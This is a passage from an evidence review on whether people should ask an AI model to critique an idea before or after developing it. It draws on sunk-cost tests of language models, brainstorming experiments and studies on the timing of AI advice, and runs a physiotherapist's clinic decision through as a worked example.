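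Later tests of single models have produced conflicting results. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) tested gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model. Mentioning a past investment made no difference in nine of twelve conditions and changed the share of decisions to continue by less than 2 percentage points in the other three. The change in people is about 35 points. But the scenarios stated that continuing had poor prospects and that abandoning the project was more cost-effective, which made the right answer fairly obvious. Bose also cites tests of eight models that found weak or negligible effects. By contrast, *CogBias* (2026) cites work by Malberg and colleagues in which models recommended continuing with failing projects when the prompt mentioned sunk costs.

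Models can also persist when nobody asks them whether to continue. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, gave models a question, documents to search, and a record of ten earlier steps, which either had led to a dead end or were neutral searches. Eight of the nine models tested, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were less likely to change strategy after the dead end than after the neutral searches. For seven of them, the difference was between 3.6 and 17.4 percentage points. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next changed strategy in 87% of trials after the neutral searches and 23.5% after the dead end.

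Whether the prompt described the earlier work as the model's own or a previous assistant's made no detectable difference. The models seem to have followed the direction of the existing text, rather than defending a choice they had made, as Staw's students did.

The physiotherapist could therefore get different results from two requests that both seem to invite criticism. If she asks whether the clinic is worth opening at all, she is asking for a decision, and most of the single-model tests suggest that past investment has little influence on the answer. If she asks how to fix the plan's weak points, she is asking the model to continue with the plan, and it may do so even when the best advice would be to stop.

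## What early criticism costs good ideas

Asking for objections first may keep the physiotherapist from becoming attached to a bad plan, but it may also lead her to drop a good idea too soon. If she asks what is wrong with opening a second clinic before she has chosen premises, staff or prices, the assistant can only name problems that second clinics tend to have. A good plan would address each of these problems, but she hasn't made one yet.

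### Objections that fit almost any idea

An objection helps her decide only if it is more likely to come up for bad ideas than for good ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she gives the clinic a 50% chance of succeeding. An assistant given only the bare idea might warn about staffing for 95 out of 100 clinics that would fail and 90 out of 100 that would succeed. The warning should then lower her estimate only to about 49%, which is 90 / (90 + 95).

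Now suppose she has a budget, and the assistant finds that the clinic would lose money even with a full appointment book. If it would find this problem in 60 out of 100 failing clinics and 10 out of 100 successful ones, her estimate should fall to about 14%, or 10 / (10 + 60). The two objections may sound equally serious, but if she gives them equal weight, she will drop good ideas because of warnings that apply to nearly everything.

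Some ideas also become good only once their details are worked out. Being unable to run two sites at once looks like a fatal problem until she remembers the former colleague who wants a job and could manage the new one. She may not think of the colleague until a plan includes a manager's salary.

She will also probably never find out that she turned down a clinic that would have prospered, so experience won't teach her to avoid that mistake. It will teach her to avoid opening bad clinics, because she will know within a year or two if one fails.

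However, critique first costs her a good idea only if she reads the objections and never asks for the plan that might answer them.

### Banning criticism and encouraging it

The best-known rule for protecting new ideas is to postpone criticism. It comes from Alex Osborn, an advertising executive who described brainstorming in his 1948 book *Your Creative Power*. He thought creativity was "so delicate a flower" that discouragement often nips it in the bud, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Improve Creative Brainstorming With Constructive Criticism*. In brainstorming, five to ten people suggest as many ideas as they can for a specific problem, welcome wild suggestions, and build on each other's. Osborn's rules, quoted in IO+'s *The value of a good brainstorm and how to make it work*, put off criticism "until the next day". Brainstorming therefore develops ideas before criticizing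 them.

*The Liberating Role of Conflict in Group Creativity* (Nemeth, Personnaz and colleagues, 2004) tested this rule by telling some groups to break it. Students in groups of five, 52 in California and 39 in Paris, had 20 minutes to think of ways to reduce traffic congestion, and one person in each group wrote down the ideas. Some groups got no further instructions. The researchers told the rest to aim for many solutions and say anything that came to mind. They also told half of these groups not to criticize anyone's ideas, and the other half to debate and even criticize them.

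| Instructions | Average ideas per group, US | Average ideas per group, France |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the task | 19.8 | 15.5 |
| Do not criticize | 23.7 | 18.3 |
| Debate and criticize | 24.8 | 21.0 |

In both countries, groups told to criticize produced significantly more ideas than groups with no extra instructions. They also produced more than groups told not to criticize, but that difference was not significant. Afterward, the researchers asked each person for any ideas they had held back or had only just thought of. Each person's score was the number of these ideas plus a quarter of their group's total. Across both countries, the average score was significantly higher in the groups told to criticize (7.44) than in the groups told not to (6.85).

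Encouraging criticism therefore did not reduce the number of ideas, although Osborn would have expected it to. But Nemeth and colleagues counted ideas without rating their quality, and they told both sets of groups that most studies supported their instructions. Being told that criticism helps may make it easier to give and take. People also criticized ideas while producing them, so the experiment did not compare early criticism with late criticism. Most importantly for the physiotherapist, nobody had to give up an idea because of an objection.

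A later experiment suggests that this matters. For *Cooperative Criticism* (2021), Curhan, Labuzova and Mehta ran 100 brainstorming sessions with people who had a stake in a disputed redevelopment near Boston. They encouraged criticism in half of the sessions and discouraged it in the rest. They told some groups that the planning committee would see all of their ideas (the cooperative condition) and told others to pick out their best one (the competitive condition).

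Walsh's *Should we allow criticism while brainstorming?* reports that in the cooperative condition, groups encouraged to criticize produced 16% more ideas, which outside raters judged 17% more creative. In the competitive condition, groups encouraged to criticize produced 16% fewer ideas, which raters judged 23% less creative.

The researchers argue that criticism causes conflict when people have competing goals. They support this with a laboratory study of a union negotiation, in which everyone received the same criticism. It helped when two union members worked together and hurt when a union member worked with a manager. The physiotherapist has no rival when she talks to an assistant, so her situation seems closer to that of the two union members. But the competitive groups in the redevelopment study also had to choose between ideas, as she does when she uses objections to decide whether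 to go on. The results of that study can't separate the effect of rivalry from the effect of having to choose.

### Judging an idea before it is developed

Brainstorming studies mostly measure how many ideas people produce. The physiotherapist already has an idea and needs to know how well anyone can judge it this early. Justin Berg, who studies creativity at Stanford, tested this in five experiments that Walsh (2019) describes. Typically, people came up with three ideas for a creative project, such as a new piece of fitness equipment or a way to keep people awake in self-driving cars. They ranked the ideas from most to least promising and then developed one. Experts and consumers later rated how creative the results were.

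People's rankings held up when they spent only a little time on development, but when they spent longer, the idea they had ranked second tended to turn out the most creative. Raters also found these second-ranked ideas more abstract than the ones ranked first. Berg's explanation is that people can see a concrete idea's merits immediately, while an abstract idea doesn't yet have enough detail for that.

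This is the most direct evidence here that people undervalue ideas they have not developed. It also shows that their early judgments have some value, because they usually ranked their best idea second, not last. Someone with several ideas could reasonably drop the weakest and develop the top two. Berg recommends this when there is time, starting with the riskier idea so that the safer one does not anchor their thinking. With an assistant, developing the second idea takes only a few more minutes.

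However, the experiments measured creativity, and a physiotherapy clinic can do well without being original. People also ranked their own ideas without reading any objections. Objections might make abstract ideas look even worse, or draw attention to risks that people had missed in their favorites.

Berg also found that people were better at spotting their most promising idea if they first asked why each idea was good, instead of how. The prompt for a clinic plan is mostly about how. A shorter prompt might therefore protect a vague idea just as well: "Why might a second clinic be a good idea, and what would have to be true for it to work?" The physiotherapist would then have something to test, but no staff rota or opening date to become attached to.

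People who worry about early criticism often point to famous rejections. Lee (2016), in another article on Berg's research, lists Harry Potter, *Star Wars* and the telephone among the successes that experts initially turned down. Experts can reject good ideas, but we can't tell from these cases how often they do, because the same publishers and studios also turned down many projects that would have failed, and few people remember those.

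### What the first material does to the idea

Early criticism could also change a good idea even if it doesn't lead anyone to abandon it. In *The Primal Mark*, Berg (2014) studied how an idea depends on the content people start from, which he calls the primal mark. In his experiments, people who started from familiar material developed more useful but less novel ideas than people who started from new material. Starting with something new and then adding familiar elements tended to produce ideas that were both novel and useful.

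Suppose the physiotherapist's idea is to treat runners in the evenings at the town's athletics track, with no premises of her own. If she asked the assistant for objections first, it would start with familiar concerns about privacy, equipment and bad weather. The resulting plan might address them all by moving her into an ordinary unit with a reception desk, which would be a sensible clinic but would abandon her idea of working at the track.

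Berg did not use objections as starting material, so this is only a guess from his results. The same reasoning counts against asking an assistant for a plan too early. If her first message mentions only a second clinic, the assistant will probably describe a typical one, and that familiar plan becomes her starting point. Berg's results are a reason to write down what is unusual about the idea before asking the assistant for anything.

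### Protecting an idea without accepting it

In *Butterfly Ideas*, the blogger Elizabeth Van Nostrand compares an undeveloped idea to a butterfly that a friend crushes and then holds up as proof that butterflies can't fly. She suggests telling people in advance that an idea is a "butterfly idea", so they know that it needs encouragement and isn't ready for serious criticism. Friends can then help explore it without implying that they agree with it or will act on it.

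One of Van Nostrand's examples shows how this protection can have a drawback. She began arguing against a friend's idea that would have required expensive action from her, but stopped when the friend objected. They then had a long talk about the friend's goals and reasoning. Within a week, all of her objections had proved correct and they dropped the idea. Van Nostrand still thinks the conversation was worthwhile because she learned what her friend wanted, but she says it took a fair amount of time and effort, and that she would not have done it for someone less close.

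So her early objections were right, and delaying them was worthwhile only because the discussion had another benefit. Exploring an idea with an assistant takes much less time and doesn't use up a friend's patience. But the physiotherapist may learn less from it, unless working on the plan helps her discover what she wants from a second clinic. She might find, for example, that she mainly wants to spend less time treating patients and more time training staff, which she could do without moving.

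Van Nostrand also applies the idea to worries. A start-up where she worked had a keyword for "I have a vague worried feeling I want to discuss without justifying". People could use it to raise concerns before they had a solid argument, and the company dealt with problems earlier. People can dismiss an undeveloped objection as easily as an undeveloped plan. If the physiotherapist feels uneasy about the landlord but can't say why, she could ask the assistant to help her develop the worry as carefully as it develops the plan for the clinic.

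A more formal proposal comes from de Jong, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025), in *Confirmation Bias as a Cognitive Resource in LLM-Supported Deliberation*. It has three steps for people preparing for a group discussion:

1. Each person comes up with ideas and arguments without an AI.
2. A language model helps them put their case more clearly and find supporting evidence.
3. The model challenges the case with questions and counterarguments.

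The proposal draws on Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's argumentative theory of reasoning, which holds that people reason mainly to persuade others and to evaluate what others say. On this view, confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for one's existing beliefs, can be useful in a group because each member builds the strongest case for one position and the others find its flaws. Working alone at first also keeps people from all starting with the same AI-written suggestions.

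De Jong and colleagues have not tested their proposal in an experiment, and it suits groups better than someone deciding alone. They suggest that the model should mildly affirm people's reasoning before criticizing it, so that they become more invested in defending their positions. In a group, other people can correct the resulting bias. The physiotherapist would go from the conversation to the landlord's office more attached to her plan, with nobody to argue against it. She could still use the first step, which has no downside and fits Berg's advice on starting material, but she would be better off without the affirmation.

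### Starting with the problem

Both workflows begin with a proposed solution. *Hold Off On Proposing Solutions* (Yudkowsky, 2007) recommends discussing the problem first. It quotes the psychologist Robyn Dawes on Norman Maier, who studied how groups solve problems. Maier noticed that groups suggest solutions almost immediately. They then spend their time debating those suggestions, people become attached to their own, and nobody proposes anything better. His rule was that a group should discuss the problem as thoroughly as possible before anyone suggests a solution.

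Maier demonstrated the rule with a role-playing exercise. Three assembly workers of different ability rotate between three jobs of different difficulty, partly because the ablest worker wants to avoid boredom. An efficiency expert says that productivity would rise by 20% if each worker stayed in the job that best matched their ability. Groups without the rule immediately began arguing about productivity versus boredom and the workers' freedom. Groups with the rule were much more likely to find a compromise that raises productivity by 19%, in which the two abler workers rotate and the third keeps the easiest job.

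*Hold Off On Proposing Solutions* adds that people often settle on an answer before they realize it. In one study it cites, 24 people facing a choice gave an average probability of 66% to the option they expected to pick. If those probabilities had been accurate, about eight of them would have picked the other option, but only one did.

The evidence for Maier's rule is second-hand, and the quoted passage omits the success rates behind "much higher probability". The exercise also had a good compromise for groups to find, which real problems may lack. Some of the benefit may come from stopping people from defending their suggestions in front of each other, which doesn't apply to one person using an AI assistant.

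Both workflows start from a proposed solution, a weakness the rule still exposes. The physiotherapist may want a second clinic because her patients now wait six weeks for an appointment. Staying open later in the evening or hiring another physiotherapist might solve that for much less money, but asking for objections or a plan keeps the conversation on the second clinic. She could instead begin with a prompt that doesn't mention the clinic: "My patients wait six weeks for an appointment. What could be causing this, and what would a good solution have to achieve?"

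Someone who already has a solution in mind can set it aside, even if she can't forget it. A reader who commented on the essay had taken a course in TRIZ, a problem-solving method. The course taught people to write early solutions down, use them to examine the problem and evaluate them later.

### When caution pays

If early criticism stops more bad ideas but also more good ones, an invented example can show how much harm a bad idea must do before the extra caution is worthwhile. Suppose that 20 out of 100 ideas are good and 80 are bad. When critique comes first, people reject 60% of the bad ideas and 30% of the good ones. When elaboration comes first, they reject 40% of the bad ideas and 10% of the good ones. Each good idea they pursue gains 10 units, and each bad idea they pursue loses L units.

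| | Critique first | Elaboration first |
|---|---|---|
| Sound ideas pursued | 70% of 20 = 14 | 90% of 20 = 18 |
| Unsound ideas pursued | 40% of 80 = 32 | 60% of 80 = 48 |
| Total gain | 14 × 10 = 140 | 18 × 10 = 180 |
| Total loss | 32L | 48L |
| Net result | 140 − 32L | 180 − 48L |

Critique first is better when 140 − 32L is greater than 180 − 48L, which means L > 2.5. It loses four sound ideas, worth 40 units in total, but avoids 16 unsound ones. If each unsound idea loses 1 unit, elaboration first yields 132 units and critique first yields 108. At a loss of 4 units each, critique first is ahead, with 12 units compared with −12.

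Critique first is the best choice only when L is between 2.5 and 4.375. Above 4.375, it also produces a net loss, and people would do better to reject every idea. If L is below 0.625, pursuing all 100 ideas beats both workflows, because even the more lenient one rejects too many good ideas when failure does almost no harm.

The threshold depends heavily on what share of ideas are sound. If half were, asking for critique first would lose 10 sound ideas to avoid 10 unsound ones, so it would be better only if L were greater than 10. An experienced clinic owner with a good record should therefore worry more about dropping good ideas than a beginner should.

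The threshold also depends on how much time and effort it takes to develop an idea. Asking for elaboration first means developing all 100 ideas, while asking for critique first means developing only the 46 that survive the objections. If each plan takes 0.5 units of time and effort, skipping the other 54 saves 27 units, and critique first is better whenever L is greater than about 0.8. If an assistant can make plans with almost no time or effort, the threshold returns to 2.5.

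If developing an idea makes people attached to it, they might reject only 20% of the unsound ideas afterward. Elaboration first would then let through 64 unsound ideas instead of 48, and critique first would be the better choice whenever L was greater than 1.25. Nobody knows the real rejection rates for either workflow, so the physiotherapist would need to find them out before she could use this example to choose.

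The five-year lease favors the more cautious workflow. She can't end it early, so a bad decision would be very expensive, and she may lose little by missing this unit if others will become available. Renting a treatment room in the next town one day a week would cost much less if it failed, so she could develop that idea before asking for objections and be less strict about them. Changing the idea so that failure costs less may help her more than changing the order of her prompts.

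The amount of detail the idea already has also affects the rejection rates. If she has only the words "open a second clinic", first adding a page on premises, staff and prices will make the objections more specific and a mistaken rejection less likely. If she already has the landlord's terms, a budget and a manager in mind, she can ask for objections straight away, because she has done much of the development herself.

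## Experiments that vary when the AI's help arrives

No published experiment appears to have tested whether people make better decisions when an AI critiques an idea before developing it or after. This should be easy to test by randomly assigning people who face a real decision to one order or the other and seeing what they decide. The closest evidence comes from experiments on when AI help arrives, most of which compare people who think before they see an AI's answer with people who see the answer first.

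### The closest match

In an online shopping experiment reported in *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 people to consider buying four products for a friend, including a camera and a dog leash. People rated each product on a five-point scale after reading its description. They then read an AI summary of customer reviews and four actual reviews, in varying order, and rated the product again after each. The summary and the reviews could each be positive or negative. Each product's positive and negative summaries covered the same features with opposite verdicts.

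The table shows how many points the AI summary moved people's ratings in its own direction. The figures come from the paper's regression and apply to someone whose previous rating was average.

| AI summary | Read before the reviews | Read after the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Positive | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Bad news from the AI had by far the largest effect when it came first. This suggests that objections to a bare idea could discourage the physiotherapist more than the same objections would after she had read a plan. But the shoppers had just read a seller's description, so they may have started with a good opinion of the product, which could fall further than it could rise.

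The reviews influenced people about equally whether they came first or second, so customers could still correct a bad first impression from the AI. In the clinic example, one assistant writes both the objections and the plan, and nobody has tested whether its plan could correct its objections in the same way.

People also underestimated the AI's influence. They ranked the summary as more helpful than the reviews in about 16% of cases, but it moved their ratings more in about 28%. If the physiotherapist tried both workflows on different decisions, she might misjudge which one had swayed her.

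Other researchers have varied the kind of criticism but not its timing. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested exercises meant to make people think harder about an AI-written plan. People changed their rating of the plan's readiness more often after examining its assumptions than after considering what-if questions or doing no exercise. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) suggests that an AI devil's advocate in a group might become more critical in the later stages of a discussion. The paper does not test this design idea, which would favor developing an idea before asking for objections.

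### Wrong advice before and after a judgment

Researchers were studying the timing of AI advice before ChatGPT existed. In a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen, people estimated how likely defendants were to miss a court date or be arrested before trial. They were most accurate when they made an estimate, saw an algorithm's, and then made a second one. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) asked people which ingredient in a meal had the most carbohydrate. When the AI was wrong, people who had answered before seeing its suggestion did better than people who saw the suggestion first.

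*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI when it was wrong, but also when it was right.

The same trade-off appears more clearly in an experiment by Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. They gave 150 people in Spain three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements that pointed to either guilt or innocence. One group rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low before seeing a fictitious AI system's assessment of each case, and the other group did so afterward. The AI's assessment agreed with the witnesses in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

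| Order | Right when the AI was wrong | Right in both cases when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|
| Judged the case, then saw the AI's assessment | 66% | 35% |
| Saw the AI's assessment, then judged the case | 37% | 63% |

The top row shows judgments that people made without any advice, so the table mainly measures how much the advice influenced them. Final answers are a better test of whether judging first protects people, and they show little protection. After the people in the top row saw the AI's wrong assessment, they could confirm or change their judgment, and only 43% then gave the right answer. The other group's final figure was 37%, and chance could easily produce a gap that small between groups of about 75.

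However, few people adopted the AI's wrong verdict. When its assessment was on the screen, 25 of the 150 ended up agreeing with it and 58 gave the right answer, so the remaining 67 chose "medium". The wrong advice mostly made people unsure. Agudo and colleagues ran a second experiment with 260 people, nine cases and a more sensitive scale from 0 to 100. They concluded from the two experiments that wrong advice reduces accuracy, particularly when it comes before people make their own judgment.

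### Advice on request, or after a disagreement

Overreliance means accepting an AI's output when it is wrong. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested three ways of delaying the AI's advice to reduce overreliance. People decided whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from a face-recognition model that was right 92.5% of the time.

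In the first experiment, 80 people saw the model's answer alongside the photographs in some blocks and had to request it in others. They requested it in 27% of cases, and were then more likely to follow it than when it appeared automatically. In the second experiment, 77 people always saw the model's answer but sometimes had to request a score showing how similar the faces were. They requested the score in 13% of cases, and were then less likely to follow the model. The researchers suggest that people asked for an answer when they were undecided and for a score when they already doubted the answer. Neither arrangement changed overall accuracy.

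People may likewise ask for objections in different states of mind. If the physiotherapist asks only when a plan has begun to worry her, she may be more inclined to believe the objections than someone who asks out of habit.

The third experiment came closest to giving people an objection. Its 86 participants sometimes decided alone, saw the model's answer only if it disagreed with theirs, and could then change their minds. The table compares this with showing the model's answer from the start, and its figures are percentages of all decisions.

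| Outcome | Answer shown from the start | Answer shown only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Person was wrong and the model was right | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Person and model were both wrong | 2.1% | 2.8% |
| Person was right | 92.3% | 93.2% |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two arrangements, but both beat working without the model. People could also tell good objections from bad ones to some extent. They changed their answer 59% of the time when the model was right to disagree and 16% of the time when it was wrong. Responding selectively is better than becoming more cautious about everything, although they still rejected about four in ten correct objections.

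The paper concludes that delaying advice reduces overreliance but makes people reject more correct advice. In the third experiment, though, people were wrong less often when the model was right. Most of the shared errors (1.9 of the 2.8 percentage points) came from cases where the person and the model had independently made the same mistake, so they did not disagree. The physiotherapist faces this risk if she and the assistant both assume that the town has enough patients, because asking only about the points on which they differ would never reveal the problem.

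### Ten minutes or thirty

In all these experiments, the AI gave a short answer that people could accept or reject. Developing a plan or weighing objections takes longer and has no single right answer. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) studied a task more like these in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*.

The 393 participants played city council members deciding whether to accept an offer from a company that had contaminated the local water. If they accepted, the city would drop its lawsuits and give up future claims. Participants had seven documents, including a leaked estimate of the cleanup costs, a campaign group's pamphlet and a largely irrelevant interview with the company's founder. They had to write an essay explaining their decision.

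A chatbot could answer questions about the documents. It was based on GPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed. Some people could use the chatbot only in the first third of the session (early access), some throughout (continuous access), some only in the last third (late access), and some not at all. Each session lasted either 10 or 30 minutes. In a pilot without a time limit, people took about 20 minutes.

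Essays earned a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each comment on whether a source was trustworthy. They lost points for invented facts, writing errors and repeated arguments. After writing, participants summarised as many documents as they could remember.

The researchers also measured myside bias, the tendency to reason in favor of one's own side, as the difference between the numbers of arguments for and against accepting the offer. A short essay can have a small difference because it contains few arguments. The last column therefore estimates how many arguments people gave for the side they supported less, by subtracting the difference from the total and halving the result. This estimate assumes that every argument counted for one side or the other.

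| Time | AI access | Essay score | Documents recalled | Valid arguments | Myside bias | Arguments for the other side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | Early | 3.80 | 1.96 | 3.72 | 3.13 | 0.3 |
| 10 minutes | Continuous | 3.49 | 1.85 | 3.26 | 2.63 | 0.3 |
| 10 minutes | Late | 1.86 | 1.94 | 2.58 | 2.03 | 0.3 |
| 10 minutes | None | 2.75 | 2.11 | 3.03 | 2.49 | 0.3 |
| 30 minutes | Early | 4.51 | 2.23 | 4.56 | 3.79 | 0.4 |
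| 30 minutes | Continuous | 4.71 | 2.03 | 4.42 | 3.34 | 0.5 |
| 30 minutes | Late | 5.77 | 2.56 | 5.25 | 3.42 | 0.9 |
| 30 minutes | None | 5.76 | 2.99 | 5.12 | 4.41 | 0.4 |

When people had 10 minutes, those with early access scored about twice as high as those with late access. People with continuous access also scored higher than those with late access, but neither early nor continuous access was significantly better than having no chatbot. The chatbot seems to have come too late to be useful to the late-access group, 38% of whom reported making little or no use of it.

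The pattern reversed when people had 30 minutes. Those who began on their own scored about 5.8, whether or not they later got the chatbot, while those who had it from the start scored between 4.5 and 4.7. The paper describes this as early access impairing performance, but no two of the 30-minute groups differed significantly in their essay scores. Each group had about 50 people, enough to reliably detect a difference of roughly 0.6 standard deviations but not a smaller one.

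The evidence is firmer that the effect of access depended on how much time people had. An extra 20 minutes raised scores by 3.9 points with late access and 3.0 points with no chatbot. It raised them by only 1.2 points with continuous access and 0.7 points with early access, and the 0.7-point gain was not significant. Early access therefore seems to have kept people from making good use of extra time.

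The early and late groups provide the cleanest test of order because, in the 30-minute sessions, both had 10 minutes with the chatbot and 20 minutes without it. Compared with the same groups in the short sessions, people with early access came up with only 0.28 more arguments of their own on average, while people with late access came up with 1.80 more. The early group could still open the documents after the chatbot closed, but people who had started with the chatbot tended to consult fewer of them while writing.

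Early access may also have reduced how much people remembered. In the 30-minute sessions, people with continuous access recalled about one fewer document than people with no chatbot. The difference between early access and no chatbot was slightly smaller and not quite statistically significant. This could matter when the physiotherapist meets the landlord, because she will need to know from memory which of her costs are firm and which are guesses.

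The result on myside bias may be the most useful for her. People who had 30 minutes and no chatbot wrote plenty of arguments, but nearly all were on one side. People with late access to the chatbot wrote about as many arguments and had significantly less myside bias. They gave more than twice as many arguments for the other side, by the estimate in the table.

Zhi and colleagues compared these essays just before and after the chatbot became available. Eight people who had written only arguments against the offer added an average of about two in favor, all of which had appeared in the chatbot's replies. One of them had asked whether the city should accept or reject the offer. The reply listed points on both sides, and the participant added some of the financial benefits to the essay. If the physiotherapist drafts her own case and then asks the assistant a neutral question, she might likewise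 add points from the other side.

But she should not assume it will. Only 15 of the 48 people in that group became less one-sided while they had the chatbot, and its most common use was for reassurance about arguments they had already made.

The essay score also measures how people argued, not whether they made the right decision, so someone could list six valid arguments and still accept a bad offer. A language model graded the essays, but its judgments about which arguments were present matched a human grader's about 95% of the time in a sample of 100 essays. Participants' ratings of their own critical thinking barely differed between the groups, so they probably could not tell how the timing had affected them.

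The landlord's deadline is a month away, so the physiotherapist has time to write her own page of reasons before she asks the assistant for help. If another tenant were going to sign at five o'clock today, the 10-minute results suggest she should open the assistant straight away.

### Generating ideas before or after the AI

In a smaller experiment on producing ideas rather than judging them, Qin, Yang and colleagues (*Timing Matters*, 2025) asked 60 people to think of points supporting a health claim, for example that daytime sleepiness raises the risk of certain illnesses. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, while the other half first had to write at least three ideas of their own.

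People who began alone submitted 5.6 ideas on average, compared with 3.9 for those who began with the AI. This difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.063), so it is weak evidence that starting with the AI reduces the number of ideas. The ideas of people who began alone overlapped significantly less with the AI's suggestions, but some of that difference was unavoidable because they wrote at least three ideas before seeing any suggestions. The variety of ideas within each person's list did not differ significantly between the groups.

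The effects on how people felt were clearer. Those who began alone felt more ownership (an average of 5.0 versus 4.0 on a seven-point scale) and more confidence in their own creativity. That confidence fell during the task among people who started with the AI. One of them said that the AI's speed "devalues the time that goes into my own thought process".

Qin and colleagues treat greater ownership as a benefit, which makes sense for creative work but could be a drawback for a decision. If the physiotherapist writes the first draft herself, she might think of more reasons but also become more attached to them. She could reduce that risk by writing reasons on both sides. Nobody in this experiment did that; all the participants were building a case for a claim they had been given.

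### Keeping the two judgments separate

Another approach is to collect the person's judgment and the AI's independently and combine them. Kokje and colleagues describe a 2018 face-recognition study by Phillips and colleagues in which one trained examiner's judgments, combined with an algorithm's, were perfectly accurate on the test. Combining works when the person and the algorithm make different mistakes, because some of the errors then cancel out.

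Suppose the physiotherapist estimates that the clinic will fill 35 appointments a week, the assistant's plan says 60, and the true figure is 45. She is off by 10 and the assistant by 15, but their average, 47.5, is off by only 2.5. If she reads the plan first and raises her estimate to 52 as a result, the average becomes 56, which is off by 11, because the assistant's error now affects the average both directly and through her estimate.

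Averaging helps less when both estimates are wrong in the same direction. If the true figure were 30, the average would be off by 17.5, which is better than the assistant's estimate but much worse than her own. She can't know in advance which case she is in, but writing down her estimate before she opens the plan helps protect it from anchoring and keeps it independent.

Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis of 106 studies found that people and AI together usually did worse than the better of the two working alone, with creative tasks the main exception. If the assistant is much better than the physiotherapist at estimating demand, averaging in her guess will make the forecast worse. She probably knows more than it does about her staff and her own energy, so she could give more weight to the assistant's figure on demand and to her own on staffing.

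### Is following an AI's advice anchoring?

Researchers often explain these results as anchoring, with the AI's answer as the anchor. The economist Jason Collins disputes this, arguing that moving towards an AI's answer can be sensible because it may contain useful information, unlike the number on Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune.

In *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, Collins (2025) criticises a 2022 paper by Rastogi and colleagues. Participants in that study used an AI's help to predict whether students would pass a class. The researchers told them that the AI was 85% accurate and arranged the practice questions to match. In the first experiment's main test, the researchers reversed some of the AI's predictions, which reduced its accuracy to 58%. Participants often followed the wrong predictions, and the researchers attributed this to anchoring bias. Collins argues that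 participants were reasonably using what the researchers had told them.

A short calculation supports Collins. Suppose someone working alone is right on 65% of yes-or-no questions, the AI is right on 85%, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the probability that it is the AI is

(0.85 × 0.35) / (0.85 × 0.35 + 0.15 × 0.65) ≈ 0.75

The person should therefore switch, unless they have a specific reason to trust their own answer this time. If the AI's accuracy is really 58%, the same formula gives about 0.43, and the person should not switch. Participants who believed the 85% figure made mistakes because the figure was false, not because they reasoned badly from it.

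Collins also points out that in the second experiment, whatever made people less likely to follow wrong predictions made them less likely to follow right ones too, so overall accuracy hardly changed. Fogliato and colleagues found the same pattern among the radiologists. Collins thinks the more common problem is people departing too far from good advice. In one experiment that Collins reanalyses, some participants could change a statistical model's forecasts, and one group's changes made the forecasts less accurate.

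But this argument doesn't explain why order should matter. The rules of probability give the same answer in either order, so if people with the same information end up with different final answers, something other than sensible trust must be involved. In the criminal cases, the difference between the two orders was only 6 percentage points and could have been due to chance. So for short verdicts, there is little evidence of anchoring beyond the ordinary influence of advice.

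The evidence is stronger for longer tasks like the council essay, where starting with the chatbot seems to have limited what people found later. They may have been anchored, perhaps because the chatbot's points brought similar ones to mind, as the selective accessibility model would predict. They may also have felt they had enough material and stopped looking. The remedy would depend on the cause, since people who are anchored need reasons to doubt the first answer, while those who stopped too soon need a reason to keep working.

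The 60 in the clinic plan falls somewhere between a random number from a wheel of fortune and a tested forecast. Nobody has measured how accurately the assistant predicts appointments at new physiotherapy clinics, so the physiotherapist can't put its accuracy into the formula, but she can ask where the number came from. It deserves some weight if the assistant worked it out from her waiting list and the town's population, and very little if the assistant chose a typical figure to complete the budget.

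### Both workflows start with the AI

These experiments vary when help arrives, not whether it is critical or constructive. The council members could ask the chatbot for a summary, an argument or an objection at any point while they had access. The physiotherapist turns to the assistant before writing anything herself, whether she asks for critique or elaboration first, so both orders resemble early access. The results therefore can't show which prompt she should send first, but they suggest that, if she has time, she should work on the question alone before sending either.

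If she drafts the plan herself and then asks the AI for objections, the order resembles the elaboration-first one, except that she does the elaborating. If she writes down her own objections and then asks for a plan, it resembles the critique-first one. Either way, she would start with her own thinking, and doing that seems to have helped the council members who had 30 minutes.

A direct test could combine the two questions by having half the participants write a page of their own before using the assistant, while the other half go straight to it. Within each half, researchers would randomly assign people to ask first for objections or first for a plan, and everyone would then decide. If the order of the prompts mattered only for people who had written nothing, that would suggest that writing a page first protects people from the influence of whichever reply comes first.

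Such a test would need about 400 people for each order of prompts, or 800 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. That is roughly twice as many people as Zhi and colleagues recruited for all eight of their groups.

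## What objections from an AI do to people's judgment

Objections help the physiotherapist only if they change her mind more often when she is wrong than when she is right. If the assistant's objections don't do this, it hardly matters whether she reads them before or after the plan. Psychologists studied human critics long before chatbots existed, and more recent experiments have used an AI as the critic.

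### Assigned critics and sincere dissenters

A devil's advocate is someone assigned to argue against a plan, whatever they privately think. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that people who heard from a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who did not. Valacich and Schwenk write in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* that the practice also improved group performance, compared with relying on experts without any built-in disagreement.

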